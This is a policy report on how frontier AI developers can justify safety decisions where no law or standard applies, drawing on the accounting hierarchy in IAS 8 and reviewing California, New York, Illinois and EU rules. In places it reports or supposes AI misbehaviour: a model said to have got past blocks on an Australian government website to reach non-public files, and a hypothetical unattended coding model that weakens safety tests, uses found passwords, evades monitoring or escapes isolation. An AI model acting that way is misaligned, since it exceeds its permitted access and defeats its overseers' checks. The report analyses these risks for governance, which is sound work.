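# How AI developers can make defensible safety judgments before a standard exists

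## When does a frontier AI safety decision have no applicable standard?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. These companies regularly decide whether to train a model further, use it internally or release it. Often no law, technical standard or company rule determines whether their planned precautions are enough. AI developers have no agreed procedure for such cases, unlike accountants, who have a written procedure for choosing an accounting treatment when no rule applies.

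One such decision arises when a developer's researchers want to let a new model that writes software well work overnight, unattended, on the company's own research code. That code trains and tests the company's next models. A careless model, or one whose aims differ from what its developer intended, could introduce a flaw that nobody notices for months. It could also weaken the tests meant to catch such flaws, or find a password and use it to reach other systems. The company can cut off internet access, set a second model to monitor the first, or have engineers read every change before it takes effect. Each precaution takes time or money, and the company has to decide how much precaution is enough.

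The first place to look for a standard is the company's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards (technical or organisational measures that make harm less likely or less severe). For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts the risk of cyberattack into three tiers. A model can reach the top tier by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI tests each covered model before release, judges how much risk remains after safeguards, and does not release the model if that risk is too high.

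The framework that OpenAI published to satisfy regulators does not specify what a model running unattended overnight needs. It covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders. It covers internal use, where the risk is that a model gets round oversight, only "in some cases", and it does not list them. The researchers may find more guidance in the company's older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach and which includes practices beyond what the law requires.

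### Four kinds of gap

From here on, an applicable standard means a law, technical standard or published company rule that specifically covers the decision and sets out what is sufficient. A gap is a decision with no applicable standard. Gaps arise in four ways, and each leaves the developer with a different amount of guidance.

In the plainest case, no rule mentions the matter at all. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got round blocks on an Australian government website and reached non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Once OpenAI knew, it had to decide whom to tell and how fast. The government ordered a review in September, after the company had reported the access. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the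 reviewers recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, which suggests that Australia had no such requirement. General privacy or computer-crime law may have been relevant, but no rule addressed an AI developer whose model had gained access to a government system.

More often, a rule plainly covers the decision but leaves open what would satisfy it. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) (SB 53), requires large developers to describe how they approach "applying mitigations" against catastrophic risk and how they review whether those mitigations are adequate. The Act does not define what counts as adequate. A company whose engineers read every change the overnight model makes and one whose engineers read one change in a hundred could both describe their approach and comply with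 that clause.

Sometimes a rule contains a threshold, but nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, provide an example. A model belongs in the middle tier if it can, among other things, "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). If testers find no evasion, the model may be unable to evade them or may have just done so, and more clean results of the same sort will not show which. The tier describes a real danger, but the evidence for placing a model below it becomes unreliable at about the level where the tier begins.

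OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence, and it regards a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. This caution is a sensible default, but the developer must still choose safeguards for a danger whose size it does not know. OpenAI also calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself. The company cannot fully study nuclear weapons risk outside a classified setting because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

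Finally, a rule may not cover events that happen after it is written. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which California's legislators defined in 2025. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception counts only if the model uses it against its own developer's controls. In the Australian episode the next year, the model reached non-public government files. The prime minister said that it obtained no personal details, EconoTimes reported, and nothing in that account suggests that anyone was hurt or that the model deceived OpenAI. California's reporting rule would not cover the same event.

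The Act's scope may also become outdated. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is a proxy for capability, used because a developer can count operations before it knows what a model can do. If developers learn to get the same abilities from fewer operations, a dangerous model could fall outside the Act. Legislators foresaw this and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can act on the recommendation.

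A single decision can fall into several of these gaps at once. For the overnight model, California's law imposes a duty without a test for meeting it, and a framework like OpenAI's sets a threshold that cannot be measured. Developers may also see a gap where none exists because the existing rule is inconvenient, so it is best to define gaps narrowly. A company that does not know which safeguards are sufficient must still report certain incidents and must not mislead the public.

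### What binds developers in December 2026

SB 53, which California's governor signed on 29 September 2025, is the most developed of the laws now in force. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), incident response and internal governance.

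The Act depends throughout on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

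The phrase "single incident" excludes a lot. An overnight model that quietly corrupted a year of safety experiments might injure nobody in any one incident, and the damage would show only later, in the models those experiments had cleared. A developer could include this in the definition as a route to catastrophe, or leave it out without obvious bad faith.

The Act does address internal use, which makes California's law more useful here than one that applies only from release. A framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that a model gets round oversight inside the company. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The public sees much less, because these summaries are exempt from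 California's public records law and a developer owes a public transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the Act defines as making it available to a third party.

The first of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Act names no specific standard, does not rank the three sources, and offers no guidance for cases where they conflict or do not exist. It requires the developer to describe how it uses them, which a company could do quite briefly.

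Enforcement gives the company's own framework some legal force. The penalty clause, reproduced in full in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), lets the state's Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company in the category. The clause may also give companies some reason to write vaguer frameworks, because a promise of "appropriate" review is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise of human review for every change. A developer can also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

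New York nearly adopted a real test of sufficiency. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repeals the earlier article, drops the prohibition, and adopts California's ten topics and its definition of catastrophic risk (New York State Senate, 2026, S. 8828).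 An "unreasonable risk" test would have left much to judgment, but it would have made the outcome of that judgment a legal question.

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than California's in places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and might close some gaps in time. However, the additional requirements specifically mentioned in the law concern reporting and publication, not the strength of safeguards.

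Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition and ten topics. The framework duty and the annual audit both begin in 2028. An auditor will examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and reporting section, and will assess the developer's internal controls. That section also contains no test of whether safeguards are sufficient, so an auditor could confirm that a company did everything it promised in its framework without having to ask whether the promises were adequate.

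In Europe the binding law is the EU's AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the detail. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies show compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who chaired working groups for the Code, wrote its safety and security chapter. When the Code appeared in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

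OpenAI's framework is also the public summary of its safety and security policy under the Code, so it gives some idea of how a developer follows the Code in practice. OpenAI defines risk tiers, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, allows a safety margin and records why the result is acceptable. This procedure is more demanding than California's list of topics. But OpenAI sets the tiers itself, and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly by what it calls "a holistic judgment" of the evidence.

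On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies in Australia, but the plan is not yet binding. Companies would have to keep security controls across development and deployment, manage serious model risks, permit independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and comply with updated standards as the technology changes. The last duty is the only one that directly addresses outdated rules, and it assumes that somebody will write the standards and keep them current. EconoTimes reported that the government had not set penalty amounts or a date for the legislation. In an earlier release, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton had promised a set of Australian Standards for AI.

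In December 2026, a large Californian developer with an overnight model above the computing threshold must therefore have a framework that covers extensive internal use, follow it, send the state a summary of any risk assessment, and be truthful about all of this. These duties don't determine whether the model may have internet access.

### Why the gaps persist

Standards take longer to write than AI capabilities take to change. In Illinois, for example, about 18 months separate the governor's signature from the start of the framework duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) points out that in the year after California passed SB 53, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These risks were hypothetical when California's legislators were drafting the bill.

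A legislature could still write detailed rules, but Ziosi and colleagues explain why it might hesitate in a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. On this account, SB 53 deliberately leaves open which safety measures are sufficient. Companies design their own risk management but must disclose evidence, and government can check their claims so that later rules can be based on evidence. This approach makes good sense where nobody yet knows which safeguards work, but companies must make consequential decisions in the meantime with little help from the law.

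Independent standard-writers also lack much of the evidence they need. Anyone writing a standard for unattended research models would need to know how often such models misbehave, which monitors catch them and what the monitors miss. That knowledge comes from running the models inside the companies, which also employ many of the people able to interpret it. SB 53 gives the state government some of this information, but outsiders will see less. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, and the state's first incident report, with anonymised and aggregated data, is not due until 2027.

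The sources tend to refer to one another. California's law directs developers to standards and industry consensus. OpenAI's framework cites "industry best practices" and "frontier safety laws in relevant jurisdictions", along with ISO 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages AI, and the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. These help with process, but a developer who follows the references to find a sufficient set of safeguards for the overnight model could easily end up back where it started.

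### Defensible, correct and documented judgments

When no standard applies, nobody can check a developer's decision against a rule, but they can still judge whether it was defensible. A decision is defensible if a competent outsider who has seen the unfavourable evidence as well as the published summary could find it reasonable, given what the developer knew or could have known at the time, even if it turns out to be wrong. The definition includes what the developer could have known because otherwise a company could make its decision easier to defend by not running a test.

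A defensible judgment differs from a correct one. Suppose a developer gives the overnight model open internet access and all of the company's passwords, tests nothing, and no harm follows. That decision is not defensible, even though it turned out well. Another developer isolates the model, tries it for a month on unimportant code and keeps engineers in charge of any change to the safety tests, but the model escapes through a flaw in the isolation software that no one had discovered. That developer's judgment was defensible, although it was wrong. If the software's maker had published a fix a week earlier, the judgment would probably not be defensible, because the developer could have known about the flaw.

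A documented judgment is not necessarily defensible. A company can produce forty signed pages that its staff wrote after the run had started and that mention only the tests that went well. Still, a record is close to necessary, because an outsider has no way to find a decision reasonable if the company recorded nothing, however carefully it reasoned. Under OpenAI's framework, when the company accepts a risk, it documents a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. This is useful because a reader who knows those conditions can check whether they have occurred.

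The law contains one similar test. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts a statement that was made "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". New York and Illinois copied the wording. The exemption covers what a company tells the public about its risks, but not its decision to take them. It also requires good faith, which is harder for an outsider to establish than reasonableness.

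The definition allows more than one answer by design. One company may require an engineer to read every change the overnight model makes, while another may require this only for changes to tests and monitoring code, and an informed outsider might accept both. That outsider should reject the judgment of a company that never asked which systems the model could reach.

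## How do accountants choose a treatment when no rule applies?

Accountants also have to make decisions that no rule covers, and they cannot put them off, because a company must publish accounts every year. In much of the world, listed companies prepare these accounts under IFRS Accounting Standards, which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issues. When no standard covers a transaction, a company follows the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8) to choose an accounting policy, meaning the principles and practices it uses to record that kind of transaction.

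IAS 8 has a new title. In 2024 the IASB moved several rules on disclosure and fair presentation into it from an older standard, IAS 1. The enlarged version applies together with IFRS 18, which takes effect for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, according to JD Supra's *CSA Proposes Amendments to Non-GAAP Disclosure Requirements in Response to IFRS 18*. The paragraph numbers below refer to the enlarged version.

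### The order in which a company must look

If a standard specifically applies to a transaction, the company must use it (paragraph 7), even when it conflicts with the IASB's Conceptual Framework, the agreed objectives, definitions and principles from which the board derives its specific rules. The IFRS Foundation's *Guide to Selecting and Applying Accounting Policies* (2019) gives the example of a government levy. Any company that earns revenue in 2021 must pay the levy, but the government calculates the amount from the company's 2020 revenue. Under the specific rule, a company that starts to earn revenue on 3 January 2021 records the liability on that day. The Conceptual Framework might place the liability in 2020, because the company had already earned the revenue that fixed the amount and may have had no practical way to avoid trading the next year.

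The IASB also keeps the gaps in its standards small. IAS 37, its standard on provisions, covers every liability of uncertain timing or amount that no other standard covers, so a company with an unusual liability will usually find a standard that applies. In 2018 the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which answers questions about how to apply the standards, decided that transactions between companies under common control are not generally exempt from them. A company has to apply a standard to such transactions unless the standard specifically excludes them.

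When no specific standard applies, management must use its judgment, and paragraph 10 requires the resulting information to be reliable and relevant to the economic decisions of the people who use the accounts. To be reliable, the accounts must faithfully represent the company's finances and reflect the economic substance of a transaction, not merely its legal form. They must also be neutral (free from bias), prudent (cautious under uncertainty) and complete in all material respects.

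Paragraph 11 then lists the sources that management must consider, "in descending order". The requirements in IFRS standards that deal with similar and related issues come first. The definitions, recognition criteria and measurement concepts in the Conceptual Framework come second. (Recognition criteria determine whether an item goes on the balance sheet or in the profit and loss account.) A company uses the concepts only to the extent that it finds no applicable requirements on similar issues.

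Under paragraph 12, management may also consider recent pronouncements of other standard-setters that use a similar conceptual framework, other accounting literature, and accepted industry practice, but only where these do not conflict with the sources in paragraph 11. A company therefore doesn't have to follow its competitors' practice, and it cannot use that practice to justify ignoring a similar standard or a definition in the Conceptual Framework.

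A company that borrows from another standard-setter's pronouncement also has to explain any change it later makes to follow that body's amendments, because paragraph 21 treats such a change as voluntary.

### A gold loan with too many analogies

The IFRS Foundation's guide works through a case in which a bank borrows gold from one party and lends it to another for the same term at a higher fee. Each borrower gets legal title to the gold and must later return gold of the same quantity and quality, though not the same bars. No cash changes hands at the start. The bank has to decide whether to show an asset and a liability for the gold on its balance sheet or record only the fees.

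It starts by looking for a specific standard, and four seem possible. The contracts are not leases, because a lease requires an identified asset and any equivalent gold satisfies these contracts. They do not fall under IFRS 9, the standard on financial instruments, because gold is a commodity and the contracts are to lend it, not to buy or sell it. The gold is not inventory, because the bank is not holding it for sale or using it up in production. The duty to return the gold is not a provision, because both the date and the quantity are certain.

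The bank must next look for standards that deal with similar issues, and here it finds several. A staff paper for the committee, the IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Commodity loans* (2016), sets out where each would lead:

| Rule the bank reasons from | What the bank records | Asset and liability for the gold? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities lending (IFRS 9) | Only the fees, as if the gold had never left its original lender | No |
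| Purchase and sale of inventory (IAS 2 and IFRS 15) | A purchase from the lender and a sale to the borrower | Yes |
| Sublease (IFRS 16) | A lease liability to the lender and a lease receivable from the borrower | Yes |
| No similar rule, so the Conceptual Framework | A duty to deliver gold and a right to receive gold | Yes |

Supporters of the securities-lending analogy argued that the bank manages gold just as it manages liquid financial assets, and that the original lender keeps the risks and rewards of ownership throughout. Supporters of recording an asset pointed out that the bank can sell, pledge or lend the gold, and that it owes gold to its lender whatever it does in the meantime. Both arguments are reasonable, but if the gold is worth $100 million, recording it as an asset adds $100 million to each side of the balance sheet, while the securities-lending treatment adds nothing. One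 respondent told the staff that the difference can be material, because the assets a bank records may affect how much capital regulators make it hold.

Banks did choose different treatments. The staff received 20 responses from standard-setters, accounting firms, regulators and banks. Seven respondents, from Asia, Canada and South Africa, said such loans were common in their jurisdictions, and all seven reported differences in treatment. Some banks relied on the Conceptual Framework, and some reasoned from the rules on financial instruments. Others treated gold like a currency, or used the inventory rules because they could find nothing better.

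The committee declined to choose, explaining in its decision, also titled *Commodity loans* (2017), that commodity transactions vary so widely that a narrow rule would help few companies and could easily have unintended consequences. It referred banks back to paragraphs 10 and 11 and told them to consider whether readers needed extra information about the accounting and the risks.

So two careful banks can follow the procedure and end up with opposite balance sheets. IFRS standards don't define "similar", and the staff thought that each bank would have to judge similarity on its own facts. The procedure does narrow the grounds on which a bank may choose. Under IAS 8, a bank may prefer the securities-lending analogy because its business resembles securities lending, but not only because it wants a smaller balance sheet, which would fail the test of neutrality. Outsiders may find it hard to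 tell which reason a bank had.

### A tax deposit with no analogy

In the guide's other worked example of a gap in the rules, a company and a tax authority disagree about whether the company owes a tax that is not an income tax. The company thinks it will probably win, but it deposits the disputed sum with the authority to avoid possible penalties. The authority will return the deposit if the company wins and keep it as payment of the tax if the company loses. The company needs to know whether the deposit is an asset or an expense.

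The treatment of the deposit depends largely on whether the company has an asset or only a possible one. IAS 37 covers possible assets, whose existence depends on uncertain future events. It would require the company to expense the deposit unless a refund was virtually certain, and a company that merely expects to win could not meet that test.

If the deposit is an asset, there may be no standard that specifically covers it. The standard on intangible assets, IAS 38, excludes money and rights to fixed sums of money. IFRS 9 would apply only if the right came from a contract, and the standard on income taxes does not cover other taxes.

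IAS 38 defines an asset, but it addresses how to separate an intangible asset from the general value of a business and how to deal with uncertainty about future benefits. A tax deposit is different because its amount is known, and the only doubt is whether the company will get a refund. According to the guide, the company may therefore find no standard on similar issues, in which case it turns to the Conceptual Framework.

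The deposit fairly clearly meets the definition of an asset. An asset requires a right that has the potential to produce economic benefits, and using a right to pay off a debt counts as a benefit. The company will either receive cash or settle its tax bill. It will benefit either way, so the asset already exists. The Interpretations Committee reached the same conclusion in January 2019, after checking the deposit against both the current definition of an asset and the previous one.

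The company still has to decide how to measure the deposit, where to present it and what to disclose, so it goes back up the hierarchy. Other standards do cover the measurement of monetary assets, so it can reason from IFRS 9 or from the rules on income tax assets. The company follows this procedure for each issue separately. It may have to rely on concepts for one issue and on an analogy for the next, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole transaction as a gap and go straight to first principles.

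### Rules against convenient choices

A company with this much discretion could be tempted to start from the result it wants, for example by borrowing only the convenient half of a similar standard. In response to a question about this, the IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Application of the IAS 8 hierarchy* (2011) says that management must use its judgment in applying "all aspects" of the standard that are applicable to the issue. The IFRS Foundation's guide explains that a company need not always apply the entire standard, but that it may be inappropriate to apply some requirements and leave out others that also relate to the transaction, which can include disclosure requirements. A bank that relies on the securities-lending rules to keep gold off its balance sheet must therefore consider the disclosures that go with them. The committee declined to be more precise because it considered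 the existing guidance sufficient, so companies must still judge when adapting a rule becomes picking only the convenient parts.

The consistency requirement in paragraph 13 is stricter. A company must apply the same policy to similar transactions unless a standard requires or permits separate categories. The gold-lending bank therefore could not use one analogy for a profitable loan and another for an otherwise identical loan that was losing money.

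Under paragraph 14, a company can change its policy only if a standard requires it or if the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. In the second case, the company must explain why the new policy is better, and it must normally restate earlier years as if it had always used that policy. Restatement removes much of the reward for switching, because the company can't make this year's profit look better while leaving last year's figures on the old basis. Under paragraph 16, adopting a policy for transactions that are new, or that differ in substance from earlier ones, does not count as a change. This exception is sensible, but it gives a company a reason to argue that this year's transaction differs from earlier ones.

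Disclosure lets readers see these choices. Under paragraph 27C, readers are likely to need information about a policy if it concerns a material transaction and the company developed it without a specific standard. Paragraph 27G also requires the company to disclose the judgments that most affected the amounts in its accounts. The IASB prefers that companies explain how they applied the rules to their own circumstances rather than summarize the rules. For the gold loan, a useful note would explain why the bank regarded the loan as similar to securities lending. Readers would learn almost nothing from a note that merely stated that the bank had exercised judgment under IAS 8.

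Under paragraph 6D, however, a company "cannot rectify inappropriate accounting policies" by disclosing them or by adding explanatory notes. This may be the most important protection, because without it a company could choose any treatment and defend it by saying that it had told everyone. An outsider can therefore read a complete and candid note and still conclude that the policy is wrong.

IAS 8 also distinguishes errors from sound estimates that turn out to be wrong. It defines an error in past accounts as an omission or misstatement that arose because the company failed to use, or misused, reliable information. That information must have been available when the company approved the accounts, and the company could reasonably have been expected to obtain it and take it into account. This is close to the test for a defensible judgment, which also covers what a developer could have known.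 A company that later finds an error must correct the old figures. If its estimate was sound at the time but events turned out differently, there is no error, and the company adjusts the figures only from that point on.

Paragraph 53 bars companies from using hindsight when they correct old figures. For example, a company that miscalculated its liability for sick leave must ignore a severe flu season that came after it approved the original accounts.

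### When a company may break a rule that does apply

Occasionally a specific rule does apply, but following it would mislead people. If management concludes that compliance would be so misleading that it would conflict with the objective of financial statements, IAS 8 requires the company to depart from the rule, unless the law or its regulator prohibits this (paragraph 6E). IAS 8 describes such circumstances as "extremely rare".

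Under paragraph 6F, a company that departs from a standard must identify the standard, describe the treatment the standard requires, explain why that treatment would mislead in this case, and describe what it did instead. It must also show the financial effect on each item for every period in the accounts, so a reader can work out the figures the rule would have produced. If the law prohibits departures, the company follows the rule and discloses the adjustments it believes a fair presentation would need.

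Management also has to consider how the company's circumstances differ from those of other companies that comply. If companies in similar circumstances follow the rule, IAS 8 presumes that compliance would not be so misleading as to justify a departure, and the company has to rebut that presumption. Under paragraph 12, a company may look to its peers for ideas when no rule applies, but when it wants to depart from an existing rule, its peers' compliance counts against it.

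### The American version

The United States used to rank its sources in the opposite order in one important respect, under a hierarchy that was part of its auditing standards from 1992 until 2008. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of listed companies, keeps the deleted text on its website. The text had four categories of established accounting principles. Formal standards were in category (a), technical bulletins and industry guides in (b), and the consensus positions of an expert task force in (c). Category (d) included staff guidance and practices that were "widely recognized and prevalent" in an industry.

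The conceptual framework ranked below all four, in "other accounting literature" alongside textbooks and articles. Accountants were to use analogy only when no established principle existed. A common industry practice therefore outranked both a well-reasoned analogy and the conceptual framework, whereas under IAS 8 it ranks below them.

The ranking of sources in the old American system was a strong default that an auditor could override with reasons. If an established principle from a lower category was relevant and the company did something else, the auditor had to "be prepared to justify" the conclusion that the other treatment was generally accepted, according to a companion paragraph that the PCAOB also preserves. When two sources conflicted, the auditor had to follow the higher one or be prepared to justify why the lower one better presented the substance of the transaction.

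In 2008 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, took over the hierarchy and addressed it to companies. Compliance Week reported that FASB did this because the company, not its auditor, is responsible for selecting accounting principles. A year later FASB gathered its standards into a single codification and reduced the four categories to one authoritative level. A chart in IAS Plus' *Major Changes to U.S. GAAP Structure Slated for July 1, 2009* shows that industry practice lost its established status with this change.

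In 2009, FASB replaced the old ranking with a much shorter rule in topic 105 of its codification (ASC 105). A company without specific guidance must first consider the authoritative principles for similar transactions, then non-authoritative sources. The non-authoritative sources, which FASB lists without ranking, include industry practice, its own concepts statements, international standards and textbooks. How much weight a source deserves depends on its relevance, how specific it is, the standing of its author and how widely companies use it. The *Wiley Practitioner's Guide to GAAP 2023* reproduces the same wording for similar transactions and the same list.

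ASC 105 has one safeguard that IAS 8's paragraphs on gaps lack. A company must not reason from a rule that prohibits its use for the transaction in question or indicates that it should not be applied by analogy. Rule-makers can therefore keep a rule from spreading to cases it doesn't suit. But an American company that finds no similar rule gets less direction than one under IAS 8, because it doesn't have to try the concepts before it turns to what its competitors do. It can also consult the securities regulator's staff.

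### The same device for reporting risks

Standard-setters have since extended this procedure beyond financial statements. In 2023 the IASB's sister body, the International Sustainability Standards Board, issued IFRS S1, its general standard for disclosing the risks and opportunities companies face from matters such as climate change or water shortages. A company applies the board's standard that specifically covers a risk, if there is one. Otherwise, it uses its judgment to find information that is relevant to investors and represents the risk faithfully. It must consider the industry-specific SASB Standards, though it may decide that they do not fit its circumstances. It may also consider the work of other standard-setters and what companies in the same industry or region disclose, as long as these do not conflict with the board's own standards.

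IFRS S1 requires a company to identify the standards, industry practice and other guidance it used, which would help an auditor. IAS 8 requires the company to disclose its policy and significant judgments, but has no separate rule that it must name the standard it reasoned from. IFRS S1 shows that a hierarchy of sources can work for risks that are hard to express in money. However, it governs only what a company tells investors about its risks, so a company could comply fully while running a very large risk.

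### How cryptocurrency stopped being a gap

Companies began to hold bitcoin and similar assets before there was a settled way to account for them. In 2018, staff at the IFRS Foundation found that listed companies with such holdings were variously applying the standards on financial instruments, inventories and intangible assets. According to IAS Plus, an accounting news service, someone at a committee meeting observed that most of these companies were reasoning by analogy from IFRS 9, the financial instruments standard. They measured their coins at current market value and reported every change in that value in profit or loss.

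The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Holdings of Cryptocurrencies* (June 2019) covers only digital currencies that use cryptography on a distributed ledger, that no government or other party issues, and that give the holder no contract with anyone. The committee classified such a coin as an intangible asset because a holder can sell it separately, it has no physical substance, and it carries no right to a fixed sum of money. The committee reasoned that it is not a financial asset, because it is neither a share in a company nor a contractual right. It is not cash either, because the committee knew of no cryptocurrency used so widely for payment and pricing that companies would measure all their transactions in it. A company that holds coins for sale in the ordinary course of business must apply the inventory standard, and any other holder must apply IAS 38, the standard for intangible assets.

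The committee had concluded that a specific standard applied, so paragraph 7 governed and the rest of the hierarchy did not apply. EY's *IFRS Developments* (2019) stated that holders could no longer use IFRS 9 or develop their own policy under IAS 8. When one respondent asked for the decision to explain how the Conceptual Framework applied, the staff replied that a company consults the framework only if it finds no specific or similar standard.

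The change could greatly affect reported profit. Suppose a company buys coins for $1 million as a long-term holding and their price rises to $1.5 million. It would report a $500,000 profit under the IFRS 9 analogy, but under IAS 38 it could keep the coins at cost and report no gain. If the coins have an active market, IAS 38 also lets the company revalue them, but it would still exclude the gain from profit or loss, while including any fall below cost.

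Many commenters disliked this outcome, although few thought the committee had misread the rules. The staff paper behind the decision, also titled *Holdings of Cryptocurrencies* (2019), reports 20 comment letters. Only three questioned the technical analysis, but 16 urged the IASB to consider writing new requirements. Some objected that the board had designed IAS 38 for assets that a business uses, such as patents and customer lists, and that cryptocurrencies did not exist at the time. The staff agreed about the history but replied that the board had deliberately made IAS 38 a catch-all that applies regardless of why a company holds an asset. That reply is convincing as a reading of the standard, but it does not really answer the complaint that the resulting figures are less useful to investors.

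The IASB had already decided in November 2018 not to write a new standard, and its staff had advised that such holdings were not yet prevalent, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Potential new research project*. Canadian securities regulators and IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, suggested that the board remove cryptocurrencies from IAS 38, which fitted them badly, while it continued to watch the market. Holders that did not treat their coins as inventory would then have gone back to developing their own policies under IAS 8.

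## What would an equivalent hierarchy for AI safety decisions look like?

Frontier AI has no counterpart to IAS 8. The hierarchy below is this report's own translation of the accounting procedure into safety terms, and no company or regulator has adopted it. Some parts translate easily, but others refer to things that do not yet exist for AI.

Earlier writers have also drawn on accounting for lessons about AI, mainly on its disclosure rules and auditors. O'Reilly (2025), in *One Year Later*, called for "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", modelled on US generally accepted accounting principles. AI companies would register, then share and report the measurements and controls they already use, and auditors would eventually set up a standards body. O'Reilly thought it was too early to write the standards themselves. When the AI Disclosures Project reposted the essay after a year's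 work, it said it "didn't get very far initially" with a common language for disclosure and had turned to companies' internal monitoring data and to technical protocols. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, likewise argue that standardised disclosure could build trust in AI as it did in securities markets.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on checking what developers do. It compares system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's tests and safeguards, to financial statements, and safety measures to a company's internal controls. It also calls for a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. Auditors would compare a developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice, but the paper does not rank these three. O'Reilly's essay does not address how a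 developer should decide before standards arrive, which is the problem that accounting's procedure for gaps in its standards deals with.

### The levels and the default

The hierarchy has a starting point, three levels and a default:

- Starting point: if a law or the developer's own safety framework specifically covers the decision and sets out what is sufficient, the developer applies it.
- Level 1: otherwise, the developer reasons from binding rules on similar risks.
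- Level 2: where no such rule settles the matter, it reasons from a conceptual framework of agreed objectives, definitions and principles.
- Level 3: it may also consult standards from other industries, technical literature and industry practice, where these do not conflict with levels 1 and 2.
- Default: if no source supports going ahead, the developer does not take the step, or takes a smaller one that it can reverse.

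If a rule covers the decision but doesn't specify what is sufficient, the requirements it does set still apply. The developer works through the levels only for what the rule leaves open, taking each issue separately, as the company with the tax deposit did.

At level 1, a rule is binding if a law or a company's published commitment requires someone to follow it for the matter it covers. The rule may concern another AI risk, another stage of a model's life or a similar danger in a different field. Even good voluntary standards belong at level 3, because no authority has decided that companies must bear the burden of following them.

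Level 2 is largely empty. Developers do not even share a definition of catastrophic risk. California's law defines it by deaths and dollar losses, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI warns that its Preparedness Framework may define the term differently from the framework it wrote for legal compliance. Until there is an agreed framework, a developer can reason only from principles it has chosen itself, and it should publish them before it has to rely on them.

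Level 3 has more material. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of five AI companies with international risk management standards. The standards have a mature vocabulary and decades of use in fields such as medical devices, but they are often abstract and were not written for frontier AI. ISO, which publishes many of them, reviews each one only every five years. The company frameworks are more specific to AI, but they often leave out how the company defines risk or why it chose a particular threshold.

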